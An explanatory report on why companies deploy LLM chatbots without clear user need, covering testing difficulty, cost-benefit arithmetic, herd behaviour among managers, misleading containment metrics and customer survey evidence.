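# AI chatbots deployed under pressure and without clear need, and the consequences for safety

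## What does it mean to say that nobody needed an AI product?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in free-form conversation, by text or voice. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies and governments have put chatbots into shops, airlines, delivery services and public offices, often next to a form, search page or telephone line that already did the job. Critics often say that nobody needed them, and some argue that an unneeded chatbot is also a safety problem, because it can give wrong answers and open new routes for attackers while adding nothing of value. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "needed" means, which a small everyday task can help clarify.

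When someone waiting for a parcel enters its number on the carrier's tracking page, the program looks the number up in a database and shows the latest entry, such as "out for delivery". The tracking page is a rule-based tool, meaning software that follows fixed steps written in advance. Forms, menus and scripted bots are also rule-based tools.

In September 2026 the carrier Chronopost became the first in France to offer its services inside ChatGPT. According to Post & Parcel's *Chronopost Launches on ChatGPT* (2026), recipients install a module and can then track a parcel or find a convenient pick-up point by typing a question, and senders can get a price estimate. Chronopost also has a tracking page. In a set-up like this, the parcel's location still comes from the carrier's records. A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply word by word, turns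 the customer's sentence into a lookup and the result back into a sentence. (From here on, "chatbot" means one that runs on a large language model, unless stated otherwise.) This saves a change of page for customers who already have ChatGPT open, but everyone else has to install a module to get information that the tracking link would have shown them.

### Why a tracking page is easier to test than a chatbot

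The tracking page accepts only a number in a fixed format. A chatbot accepts any text, including misspelled sentences, questions about two parcels at once, complaints, and messages written to misuse it. This openness is why a chatbot appeals to a customer who has lost the number or wants to know why the parcel has sat in customs for a week.

Outputs differ in the same way. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) contrasts traditional software, whose outputs typically come from a predefined, finite set, with language-model applications, where one input can have several valid answers and the reply also depends on the earlier conversation. A tracking page with twenty status messages can show the wrong one but cannot promise a refund, whereas a chatbot can wrongly promise one because it can generate that sentence like any other. This has happened to companies.

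Programmers can launch a parcel-tracking page without trying every possible parcel number, because the code treats numbers in a handful of ways (known, unknown, malformed) and a few dozen tests cover each of those along with each status message. Free text has no such short list of cases. Twelve-word messages from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words come to 10^36 combinations. Most are nonsense, but nobody can tell from inspecting the model which of the sensible ones it will treat alike. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that model behaviour is so sensitive to phrasing, and failures so sparse, that real confidence often takes tests across millions of inputs. People may also disagree about which answers are correct. Terragni therefore tests relations between answers. For instance, if a tester paraphrases a question, the answer should stay the same. Terragni's group ran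 about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 and found an average failure rate of 18%, but when they checked 937 of the flagged failures by hand, only around 62% were genuine. Those models are old, so the rates should not be applied to current ones, but knowing what to test remains difficult.

A second difficulty, which gets more attention than it deserves, is that the same model can give different answers to the same question, even with randomness set to zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts to two small models at that setting. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. With slightly reworded prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. Nicholson counted any change of wording as a distinct answer, so a harmless paraphrase scores the same as a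 contradiction.

Engineers can remove the variation between runs of the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines traced most of it to how servers group requests. The size of the group changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. In the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts, which first differed where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers changed the calculation, all 1,000 were identical, though the model ran more slowly. So "language models are random" is a poor argument against chatbots. A perfectly repeatable model would still have to handle anything a customer might type, and could still answer a reworded question differently.

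The gap is wider for chatbots that also take actions, such as issuing a refund. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing of such systems is enough. In open-source projects, only about 7–8% of the tests cover security, performance, privacy and similar requirements. A chatbot may still be the right choice, but an operator who replaces a tracking page with one gives up a tool whose faults a tester can mostly find before launch.

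### Four complaints that sound alike

People who call an AI product unneeded may mean that users never asked for it. This is often a fair complaint about where the idea came from. Deployment pressure is any push to launch AI that comes from executives, investors, rivals, vendors or politicians rather than from a demonstrated user need. But a chatbot that a company launched to please investors may still help customers, and few people ask for a tool they have never seen.

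They may mean instead that people don't use it. The UK government's guide *The People Factor* is partly about how to avoid AI tools "that go unused", and it is written for teams that have already compared a generative AI tool with other options and judged it a good solution. Even a suitable tool can go unused because people distrust it or cannot find it. Heavy use is weak evidence of need too. If a carrier takes its telephone number off the website, customers may use the chatbot only because they have no other option. Operators can then point to a high containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human employee, but that share includes customers who gave up. The resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, comes closer to measuring benefit.

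Some AI products are needed but badly built. A chatbot that quotes last year's benefit rules should be updated with this year's, and removing it might leave claimants worse off. It is hard for outsiders to tell such a product from an unneeded one, because a screenshot of a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. A list of embarrassing failures, however long, therefore cannot show that chatbots were unnecessary.

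Another version of the complaint is that a simpler tool does the job as well. Testing this claim requires comparing the chatbot with the simplest tool that does the task well enough. This version bears most directly on safety, because if a tracking page serves customers just as well, they gain nothing from any risk the chatbot adds.

The companies that sell language models give much the same advice. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends "finding the simplest solution possible" and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves agents (systems in which a model decides and carries out the steps of a task) for work that involves nuanced judgement, unwieldy rules or a lot of unstructured text. Otherwise, it says, "a deterministic solution may suffice". This advice carries some weight because both firms earn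 more when customers ignore it. But a sceptic would rule out more uses than they do. Anthropic names customer support as a natural fit for agents, and OpenAI uses the question "Where is my order?" to illustrate how one agent can pass a request to another. A tracking page answers that question best, although the example is meant to explain routing between departments, and a shop with a general help desk does have to route the question somehow.

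In its April 2020 guidance, *Using chatbots and webchat tools*, the UK government told public bodies to research what their users need, and warned that improving a website's existing content, navigation and search might take less time and money than a chatbot. The guidance also covered menu-based chatbots that follow a closed script, which this report counts as rule-based tools.

Whether a chatbot seems necessary depends heavily on what it is compared with, even when it has clearly helped. *Infobip WhatsApp assistant cuts Overseas Express queries* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that an assistant from the software vendor Infobip cut customer-service enquiries at the carrier Overseas Express by more than 60%. Customers use it to check a shipment's status, ask for contact with a courier and rate the service. Routine questions had previously been spread across phone lines, e-mail and the tracking systems.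 A drop of that size helps an overloaded support team, but a scripted WhatsApp menu with three buttons could do all three jobs. The figure therefore supports offering parcel status in an app customers already use, but doesn't show that they needed a conversational assistant.

### The comparison as a sum

The claim becomes easier to argue about in the form of a sum:

Net gain = contacts × (extra benefit per contact − extra expected harm per contact) − extra running cost − extra expected loss from attacks

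Every "extra" means extra compared with the simplest adequate tool. Benefit and harm include effects on customers as well as the operator, because a company that counts only its own savings can record a profit on a chatbot that costs its customers more than it saves the company. Expected harm is the chance of a harmful error times how bad the error is. Harm exposure is the number of people a system reaches, times the chance that it harms any given person, times how bad the harm is.

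The two examples below are invented. Each assumes 1,000,000 contacts a year and a chatbot that costs $200,000 a year more to run than the simpler tool.

| Invented example | Parcel tracking | Policy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler tool | Tracking page | Search page |
| Extra benefit per contact | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Extra expected harm per contact | $0.045 | $0.80 |
| Extra running cost a year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
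| Net gain a year, before attacks | −$195,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the parcel example, the chatbot saves a customer a few seconds, worth five cents. Suppose it also gives three more wrong answers in every 1,000 contacts, and each costs $15 in a missed delivery or a wasted trip. That averages 4.5 cents per contact, leaving a net benefit of half a cent, or $5,000 a year over a million contacts. Running the chatbot costs $200,000 a year. Even if it never made a mistake, it would lose $150,000 a year, because there was so little left to improve.

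The policy example concerns questions such as whether a person qualifies for a grant. The search page solves 40% of them and the chatbot solves 65%. If a solved question is worth $8, the extra 25 points are worth $2.00 per contact. Errors that cost $20 each rise from 1% of contacts to 5%, which reduces the gain by $0.80. The remaining $1.20 per contact adds up to $1.2 million, or $1.0 million after the running cost. Such a gap between the search page and the chatbot is plausible where there is a lot to search. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* describes a website of over 700,000 pages, a volume that makes ordinary search and navigation less effective.

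The worthwhile chatbot does far more harm than the parcel chatbot, adding $800,000 a year compared with $45,000. It leaves about 40,000 more people a year with a costly wrong answer, and most of them are not among the 250,000 whose questions it newly solves. Because a needed chatbot can be dangerous and a needless one nearly harmless, the claim that needless chatbots add risk without benefit has to be checked for both risk and benefit.

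The result is also quite sensitive to the quality of the search page, so comparing a new chatbot with a neglected page can easily make the chatbot look necessary. If better-written pages and a better index raised the search page's share of solved questions from 40% to 55%, the chatbot's advantage would shrink to ten points, worth $0.80 per contact. Its errors cost the same amount, so the operator would be left with a $200,000 loss, not counting the price of rewriting the pages.

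The last term in the sum is the hardest to estimate. A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can try to misuse it or extract data from it. A chatbot tends to enlarge the attack surface because its input box accepts any text, including prompt injection. This is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. How much an attacker can gain depends on what the chatbot can reach. One that looks up orders or changes bookings may hold access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program act inside another without a password.

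Suppose a breach would cost $50 million and the policy chatbot raises the yearly chance of one by two percentage points. This adds an expected loss of $1.0 million a year, which cancels the whole gain. No single operator could observe such a change. If the chance rose from 1% to 3%, the average wait for a breach would fall from a hundred years to about thirty-three, so five years without a breach after launch would be almost no evidence either way. An estimate of the increase has to come from many operators' experience or from an analysis of the system's design. An operator can also make the expected loss much smaller by giving the chatbot access to public pages but not customer records.

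### A part left out cannot fail

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored data. The first, economy of mechanism, applies here: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake that opens an unwanted way in does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper ways in. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the software line by line, which is feasible only if the design is small.

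They were writing about protection mechanisms. A chatbot that decides whose order details to reveal is a protection mechanism, while one that only reads out public pages is not. The first kind fits their rule badly, because the behaviour an inspector would need to check lies in billions of parameters rather than in readable lines, as Terragni notes of language models generally. The usual remedy is to put the access check in ordinary software outside the model, which keeps the part that needs inspection small.

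The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for the same habit in factories. The explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 and the gas leak at Bhopal in India ten years later both involved large stocks of dangerous material, and at Bhopal the material was an intermediate that was convenient but not essential to store. Kletz's answer was to keep less of it, because "what you don't have, can't leak". His *Inherently Safer Plants* extends the point to equipment that is not hazardous in itself, because every unnecessary part is one more thing to build and maintain, can fail, and gives people another chance to make a mistake. For example, if a storage tank is made of translucent plastic, the operator can see the level of the liquid, so the tank may need no gauge and no one relies on a broken one. A tracking link in a delivery e-mail works in much the same way, since it lets customers check on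 a parcel without asking a chatbot.

Kletz called inherently safer designs "aims, not panaceas", and noted that the safer substitute may have hazards of its own. Leaving out a chatbot can also cause harm. The search page in the invented example gives few wrong answers, but it leaves 60% of questions unsolved, and some of the people who asked them will miss a payment or a deadline as a result. Economy of mechanism puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add a part, but it doesn't determine how much the part is worth. To find that out, somebody has to measure what the simpler tool fails to do.

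## Why do companies launch chatbots that customers did not ask for?

Model vendors advise companies to start with a task, find out where the current tool fails, and only then choose a replacement. In customer service, executives often seem to decide first that the department will use AI, and a manager then looks for a use for it. Much of the survey evidence on this comes from Gartner, a research firm that sells advice on such purchases to the kind of manager it surveys.

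### Pressure, spending and returns

In October 2025 Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders, and 91% of them reported pressure from executives to implement AI. Gartner had described similar pressure in December 2024. The 91% covers AI of every kind, including tools that only staff see. The press release does not give the wording of the question, so an executive who demanded a chatbot by a set date may count the same as one who asked whether AI could help. The survey is good evidence that the push for AI comes from executives, but it gives little indication of whether that push is misguided.

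Gartner surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that their spending on AI had risen by 38% while total service budgets had grown by 2%. In a separate survey of 1,303 senior leaders across industries, run from January to April 2026, Gartner found that service functions had put a median 12% of their 2025 budget into AI, the highest share of the ten business functions compared.

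The samples differ, but together they give a rough estimate of how much AI spending takes from the rest of a service budget. If $12 of a $100 budget goes to AI, and AI spending grows by 38% while the whole budget grows by 2%, AI spending rises to about $16.60 and everything else falls from $88 to about $85.40, a cut of 3%. Gartner's analysts say that leaders are moving the money out of labour and overhead. The same leaders still rate live chat and the telephone, which both need staff, as their most valuable channels, but they expect chatbots to overtake both within two years.

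Returns have been poor so far. Only 24% of the service leaders in the 1,303-person survey showed positive financial returns across their uses of AI. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports a lower figure from a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in July and August 2026, in which 4% had achieved the return they expected. A project can earn money and still return less than expected, so the two figures are compatible. The other leaders did not necessarily lose money, since some projects are new and some managers have not measured their returns. Most departments have not reduced staff either. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) found that only 21% of 275 leaders had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%.

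Some of this disappointment is common to new customer-service technology in general. Gartner surveyed over 200 service leaders about such technology around the start of 2025 and found that it failed to deliver the desired results nearly half the time. Leaders who prepared their own organisation well were far more likely to succeed, and skill at choosing vendors helped much less. A poor return on a chatbot may therefore mean that the department was not ready for any new system.

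Gartner's commercial interest does not clearly bias its numbers for or against AI, because managers who feel pressed to buy and managers disappointed by what they bought are both likely to want a consultant. Its marketing page *Maximize AI ROI in Customer Service* calls AI returns a "critical mandate" for every service leader and offers a guide in exchange for contact details. Research from S&P Global (2025) found similarly uneven results, with 46% of companies saying generative AI had not had a strong positive impact on any objective and 19% reporting such an impact on most of theirs.

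### Copying other companies

A manager deciding whether to launch a chatbot usually has little evidence about whether it will work, but can see what rivals are doing. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how copying can make sense for each firm and still lead a whole industry to the wrong choice.

In the simplest version of the model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt a product. At the outset, the product is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It also sees what earlier firms decided, but not their trial results. If a firm finds the odds even, it tosses a coin.

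The first firm has only its own trial to go on, so it follows the result. The second firm can infer that result from the first firm's decision. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same choice, and if the two trials conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose both firms adopted and the third firm's trial goes badly. The third firm has to estimate how likely two adoptions were in each case.

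- If the product is worthwhile, the first firm adopts with a chance of 0.70. The second adopts after a good trial (0.70), or after a bad trial and a lucky coin (0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15), which makes 0.85. Both adopt with a chance of 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%.
- If the product is worthless, the first firm adopts only after a misleading trial (0.30). The second adopts with a chance of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. Both adopt with a chance of 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5%.

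The third firm's own bad trial had a 30% chance of occurring with a worthwhile product and a 70% chance with a worthless one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines all this:

Chance that the product is worthwhile = (0.595 × 0.30) / (0.595 × 0.30 + 0.195 × 0.70) = 0.1785 / 0.3150 ≈ 57%

So the third firm adopts a chatbot even though its own trial went badly. It would also have adopted one after a good trial, which means the fourth firm learns nothing from its decision. The fourth firm is in the same position as the third, and so is the hundredth. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. To an outsider it looks like a hundred endorsements, but it rests on the first two firms' decisions, one of which may have been random.

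The first two firms both adopt a worthless product 19.5% of the time. If they split, the process starts again with the third firm, which raises the final chance of a cascade on a worthless product to about 25%. The crowd is therefore right about 75% of the time, barely more often than a single firm relying on its own trial. If eleven firms published their trial results and went with the majority, they would be right about 92% of the time, but most of those results stay private.

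Chatbots fit the cascade model in some respects. Rivals can see a launch, but the results of a pilot usually stay inside the company. Rivals also can't easily tell a chatbot that handles 2% of a company's enquiries from one that handles most of them, so adoption looks like a yes-or-no choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades generally do not form when firms can adopt by small degrees and others can see the degree, because how far each firm goes then reveals its private evidence.

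The model overstates the benefits of copying because it assumes that the product is worth the same to every company. An insurer whose customers ask about long policy documents may gain a lot from a chatbot, while a parcel carrier that copies the insurer may gain almost nothing, even though the insurer chose correctly.

Direct evidence that companies copy each other is suggestive at best. In Gartner's 1,303-person survey, the uses of AI that IT leaders pursued most were cybersecurity threat detection and service-desk automation, at 54% each, but neither was among the three uses that most often produced positive returns. Gartner attributes this mismatch to hype. Accounting may also explain part of it, because the main benefit of a security tool is the attacks it prevents, which are hard to record as a return.

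### Why a manager may prefer to fail in company

A modest piece of public news may be enough to end a cascade, because everyone in it can work out that it rests on little evidence. In the example above, suppose that someone publishes the results of one failed trial after the first two adoptions. A third firm whose own trial also went badly would then see only a 36% chance that the product is worthwhile, and would not adopt it.

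Discouraging results on generative AI were public by late 2025, when S&P Global released its figures. In Gartner's survey the following spring, 85% of leaders across business functions still planned to increase AI spending in 2026. They may have expected newer models to do better, which would be reasonable given how fast models have improved. But some may have had a motive that didn't depend on returns.

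*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) proposed that managers who care about their reputation in the job market will, under certain conditions, copy other managers' investments and ignore what they themselves know. John Maynard Keynes had made the same observation in 1936, when he wrote that failing conventionally is better for a person's reputation than succeeding unconventionally.

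An invented example shows how strong this motive can be. Half of all managers are able, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. Able managers all read the evidence the same way and are right 70% of the time, while the others do no better than a coin toss. A rival company's manager has just adopted a chatbot. The board will judge its own manager by that manager's choice, the rival's choice and how the chatbot turns out. If the board assumes both choices are sincere, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that its manager is able.

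| Manager's choice | Chatbot proves worthwhile | Chatbot proves worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts, like the rival | 64% | 53% |
| Declines | 20% | 47% |

A manager who is certain that the chatbot will fail still looks better to the board after adopting it (a 53% chance of being able) than after declining and being proved right (47%). Able managers tend to agree with each other, so disagreement makes both look less able. A shrewder board would realise that every manager has this incentive and would learn nothing from a decision to adopt. Its estimate of the manager would stay at 50%, which is still higher than both figures for declining.

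Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other to protect their reputations only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes, as they do in this example. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that, outside one special case, managers with independent evidence also copy each other for this reason, and that shared mistakes only strengthen the tendency. Executives may therefore copy each other's chatbot launches even if they have not all relied on the same consultant's advice.

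In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a high reputation copy others less because they trust their own judgement more and can survive a bad outcome. Many service leaders are in a weaker position. Their departments long relied on people and procedures, and 64% of the leaders in Gartner's 2024 survey planned to spend more time learning about technology in the following year. A manager who is new to the subject and whose boss is asking about AI has little to gain from saying that the search page needs rewriting instead.

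If firms copy each other because they lack information, published trials should change their behaviour fairly quickly. But published failures may even reassure managers who copy to protect themselves, because each one makes their own failure easier to excuse. Gartner's surveys cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and both probably apply.

### Investors, vendors and staff targets

Chief executives also have to satisfy investors and other stakeholders. In October 2026 Gartner reported that 44% of chief executives struggled to show stakeholders financial returns from AI. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes shareholder proposals the group has filed at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The group wants each company to report how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much they would need to bring in to justify the investment.

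Demands like these could lead a company to offer more AI products or fewer. A company that has to report AI revenue has a reason to put AI into more of its products and charge for it, but one that has to report a return on capital has a reason to drop products that earn nothing. Unlike a retailer or airline, the four companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and need customers to use them. Ordinary companies face a vaguer expectation. S&P Global says that a message dividing companies into "haves" and "have-nots" spread among AI vendors in 2024, and that senior executives strove to be among the haves.

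Vendors can also add AI to an existing contract, so that the buyer never has to decide whether to adopt it. In 2025, Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over an example from the consumer market. ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that after Microsoft built its AI assistant Copilot into Microsoft 365, it told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, and did not mention a third option, a plan without Copilot at the old price. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a family plan (Neilson, 2025, *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*). If all 2.7 million had accepted, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year.

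However the court rules, the seller has an incentive to bundle Copilot, because it then has to persuade customers only that Word, Excel and the rest are worth keeping, not that Copilot itself is worth A$40 or A$50. The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said few people would cancel lightly because there are "limited substitutes to the bundled package", Verdict reports. Bundling also lets the seller count every subscriber as an AI customer, including those who never open the assistant.

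The same logic applies when a business's help-desk software supplier includes a chatbot at renewal. The business pays for the chatbot whether or not it switches it on, so the running cost, which was why the parcel chatbot failed in the earlier example, no longer affects the decision. The risks of wrong answers and a larger attack surface remain. A tool that nobody would have bought can look worth switching on because it seems free. An open-ended free trial has much the same effect.

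When the first product disappoints, the vendor often offers another. In a 2025 survey of 360 IT leaders, Gartner found that vendors were promoting AI agents as a fix for the shortcomings of earlier AI assistants, and that 75% of respondents were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent. The agents may well be better, but the buyer has moved from one product to the next without asking whether the original task needed either.

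Some pressure to use AI comes from inside the company, through targets for staff. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made AI use a basic expectation of every employee. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Lütke set no quota, and his memo was about how employees work, not about chatbots for customers. There is a sensible case for such a rule, because people rarely discover what a new tool can do if they never try it.

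A department that has to prove it met a target for AI use may choose a worse project to do so. A customer-service team, for example, could spend three months rewriting its fifty most-read help pages, or it could put a vendor's chatbot on top of the old ones. Only the chatbot counts as AI use, so a team following its instructions may choose it even if rewriting the pages would solve more problems.

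### How a failing chatbot can report success

A company that launched a chatbot for any of these reasons might still find out that it does not work and remove it. Whether that happens depends a lot on which metric the managers watch. The containment rate is tempting because software can calculate it from the conversation log without surveying anyone, and it translates directly into calls that the company did not have to answer.

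The chatbot's log records only whether a conversation reached an employee, so customers who gave up or left satisfied with a wrong answer count as successes.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chatbot conversations a month and makes the "talk to a person" link less visible. As a result, 10,000 fewer customers reach an employee. Of those 10,000, 1,000 solve their problem with the chatbot and 9,000 give up.

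| Monthly figures (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| Customer gives up | 30,000 | 39,000 |
| Customer reaches an employee | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Employee solves the problem | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Resolution rate, chatbot and employees together | 67% | 59% |

The containment rate improves by ten points and the department saves the cost of 10,000 calls. Nothing looks wrong in its own report, even though 8,000 more customers a month leave with their problem unsolved.

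The losses from a chatbot appear later, and in other departments' figures. In early 2026, Gartner found that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. HR Dive warns that a badly deployed chatbot can push customers back to staffed channels, or away entirely. A customer who phones the next day is counted as a new contact in the telephone statistics, and one who moves to a competitor affects the sales figures months later, with no reason recorded.

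Judging pilots by containment also makes them less reliable than the cascade model assumes. In the model, a trial is right 70% of the time, so a worthless product usually fails. When managers judge a pilot by containment, it may look good almost regardless of the product, because customers who give up raise the figure. The company learns almost nothing from such a pilot but may treat the result as solid evidence, and if it publishes the figure, its rivals may do the same.

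### When launching early makes sense

Companies can reasonably defend launching a chatbot before they are sure customers need it, because some things can only be learned by deploying one. Customers ask a chatbot questions in their own words, including questions the company did not anticipate, which it could not learn from the parcel numbers entered on a tracking page. That knowledge may be worth paying for even when the company expects the chatbot itself to fail.

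Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing a use worth $600,000. Its expected value is 0.30 × $600,000 − $100,000 = $80,000, so the company should run it, even though it has a 70% chance of failing. If many companies reason like this, most of the projects in a survey will be disappointing even though every decision was sound. Gartner's low figures for returns are therefore weaker evidence of foolish buying than they appear.

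The calculation assumes that the company stops when the pilot fails. If the company can't tell that the pilot has failed and spends another $200,000 running a useless chatbot, the expected value falls by 0.70 × $200,000 = $140,000, to −$60,000. The case for experimenting therefore depends on measuring failure reliably, which the containment rate does not do.

Gartner's September 2026 results are consistent with this. Companies that constantly tracked returns, regularly reviewed their AI projects and moved money away from weak ones reported positive returns on 81% of their initiatives. Low performers did not know the return on 29% of theirs, and roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Selection explains part of the 81%, because closing failed projects raises the success rate among those that remain, and well-run companies probably do better at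 most things. Even so, it is hard to see how a company could learn from deployment without tracking it.

Another defence of launching early is that latecomers may lose ground. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* that American companies are adopting AI too slowly, partly from caution and partly because they recruit badly. The fear of falling behind is common among risk managers. "AI-driven competitive displacement" entered the top five in Gartner's report on emerging business risks for the third quarter of 2026, as did "AI strategy miscalculation", the risk of choosing the wrong AI strategy. The report lists what people worry about, so it can't show which of the two does more damage.

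Delaying a customer-service chatbot probably harms a company less than delaying AI in general. A company that falls two years behind in using AI to design products may lose its market, but one that adds a chatbot two years late can buy a better and cheaper model than early adopters had, and can learn from whatever they published. It cannot buy knowledge of its own customers or a set of accurate, up-to-date help pages. Gibson reports Gartner's finding that the organisations furthest ahead with AI spend nearly 1.8 times as much on data and knowledge management as on the AI uses themselves. A company can start on that work before it decides whether to launch a chatbot, and better help pages would improve its search page in the meantime.

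## Did users want these features?

When customers use AI to sort out a problem with a company, they usually use an outside tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, rather than the company's own chatbot. Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. In their most recent contact with customer service, they were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots showed no statistically significant change since 2022.

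The three-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can take a problem to ChatGPT but only some companies offer a chatbot. Suppose 30% of customers used ChatGPT and 10% used a company chatbot, but only a third were dealing with a company that had one. Then 30% of the customers who could use a company chatbot did so, the same share as used ChatGPT.

The flat trend is harder to dismiss. More companies almost certainly have a chatbot now than in 2022, and language models have made chatbots much better at understanding ordinary sentences. Either change should have raised use if customers were keen to use them. The survey may miss some growth, because customers who talk to an AI voice on the phone may not think of it as a chatbot. But it would have to miss a lot to hide a rise like the one for outside tools. Kihlström (2026) reports in *Effort Inflation Puts Brand Loyalty at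 Risk, Netcracker/CSG Research Finds* that another vendor survey found customers turning to third-party AI for help.

An outside assistant is attractive because the customer already knows how to use it, it can help with an airline as well as a broadband provider, and its maker saves no money by keeping customers off the phone. But it usually can't access the customer's account. In a follow-up on the same survey, Gartner (2026) says people who start with an outside tool still come to the company to make a transaction, look up their own details or resolve something complicated.

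A company's chatbot can therefore add the most when it can act on a customer's account. Customers seem to want this, since 58% of those who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, and the figure is 74% among business customers. But a chatbot like this is also riskier to run. One that only answers general questions largely duplicates what customers already have in ChatGPT, and the simplest adequate tool for those questions may now be a clear public help page that both customers and outside assistants can read.

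If a company decides against a chatbot, its customers can still ask ChatGPT about its refund policy and get a wrong answer, and the company may never find out. A fair comparison between having a chatbot and not having one has to include these mistakes.

### Easier with AI, as long as there is a person

Half of the customers in Gartner's survey said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% said companies using it must offer a way to reach a human agent. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 37% must have held both views.

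The two views are compatible. A customer may use the human option only once in ten contacts and still consider it essential, because that one contact is about a missing payment. The option also makes the chatbot less risky to try. When Gartner asked people unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human if needed.

A manager who hides the link to an employee to improve the containment rate removes the feature that reluctant customers said they wanted most. Gartner advises against making AI a compulsory first step and warns that customers who reach a person only after several failed attempts are less likely to use the tool again.

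### One in five saw no benefit

Qualtrics, a company that sells customer-survey software and its own AI agents, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said it brought them no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general, according to the company's *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). Its *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report* puts the gap at 13 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that about 17–18% saw no benefit from AI in customer service, against 4–5% for the average AI task. Customer service also scored 10 to 12 points below average for convenience, time saved and useful information.

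More than 80% of users therefore got some benefit from AI customer support. That is a low bar, because a customer who found the chatbot easy to use has benefited even if their problem remains unsolved. CXM's *Qualtrics' UK Consumer Research Highlights Low Trust in AI* reports that, in the same research, only 35% of users worldwide said AI customer support solved their problem.

Qualtrics compares customer service with other uses of AI, which is a hard test for any customer-service tool. People contact a company because something has gone wrong, and they may need a refund that the company does not want to give. Someone asking for dinner ideas is in a better mood and will accept many different answers. To find out whether the chatbot was worth adding, Qualtrics would have to compare it with a search page or a telephone queue for the same kind of problem, because the telephone might also fail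 to help one caller in five.

The company has some interest in this result because it sells a remedy for the problem. In its report, it blames businesses for using AI to cut costs and recommends "capable AI agents" for simple requests. That interest is a reason to be careful with the word "failure", though the survey points in the same direction as Gartner's finding that customers have not taken to company chatbots.

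It is easy to read too much into preference surveys. CXM reports that only 5% of UK consumers would prefer an automated assistant. Willing, in *Qualtrics Finds Cynicism Around AI Threatens Customer Loyalty*, turns this into 95% who "would prefer not to deal with chatbots at all". But a customer who would rather telephone may still be glad of a chatbot at midnight, when nobody answers. Around 80% of the UK respondents were also judging AI-based customer service without having used it recently.

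Economists call what people say they would choose a stated preference, and what they actually choose a revealed preference. People don't have to act on their survey answers, which may reflect a general dislike of technology companies. A choice is better evidence, but only if the person knew about the alternatives and could easily have taken one.

### What changes when people know it is AI

Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu tested the effect of the AI label in a series of experiments with more than 1,000 American adults, published in 2024. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the words "artificial intelligence". People who saw those words were less likely to say they would buy the television. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* reports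 lower purchase intentions in all eight product and service categories tested. The drop was larger for things people feel anxious about buying, such as medical devices and financial services. The researchers attribute the drop to lower emotional trust.

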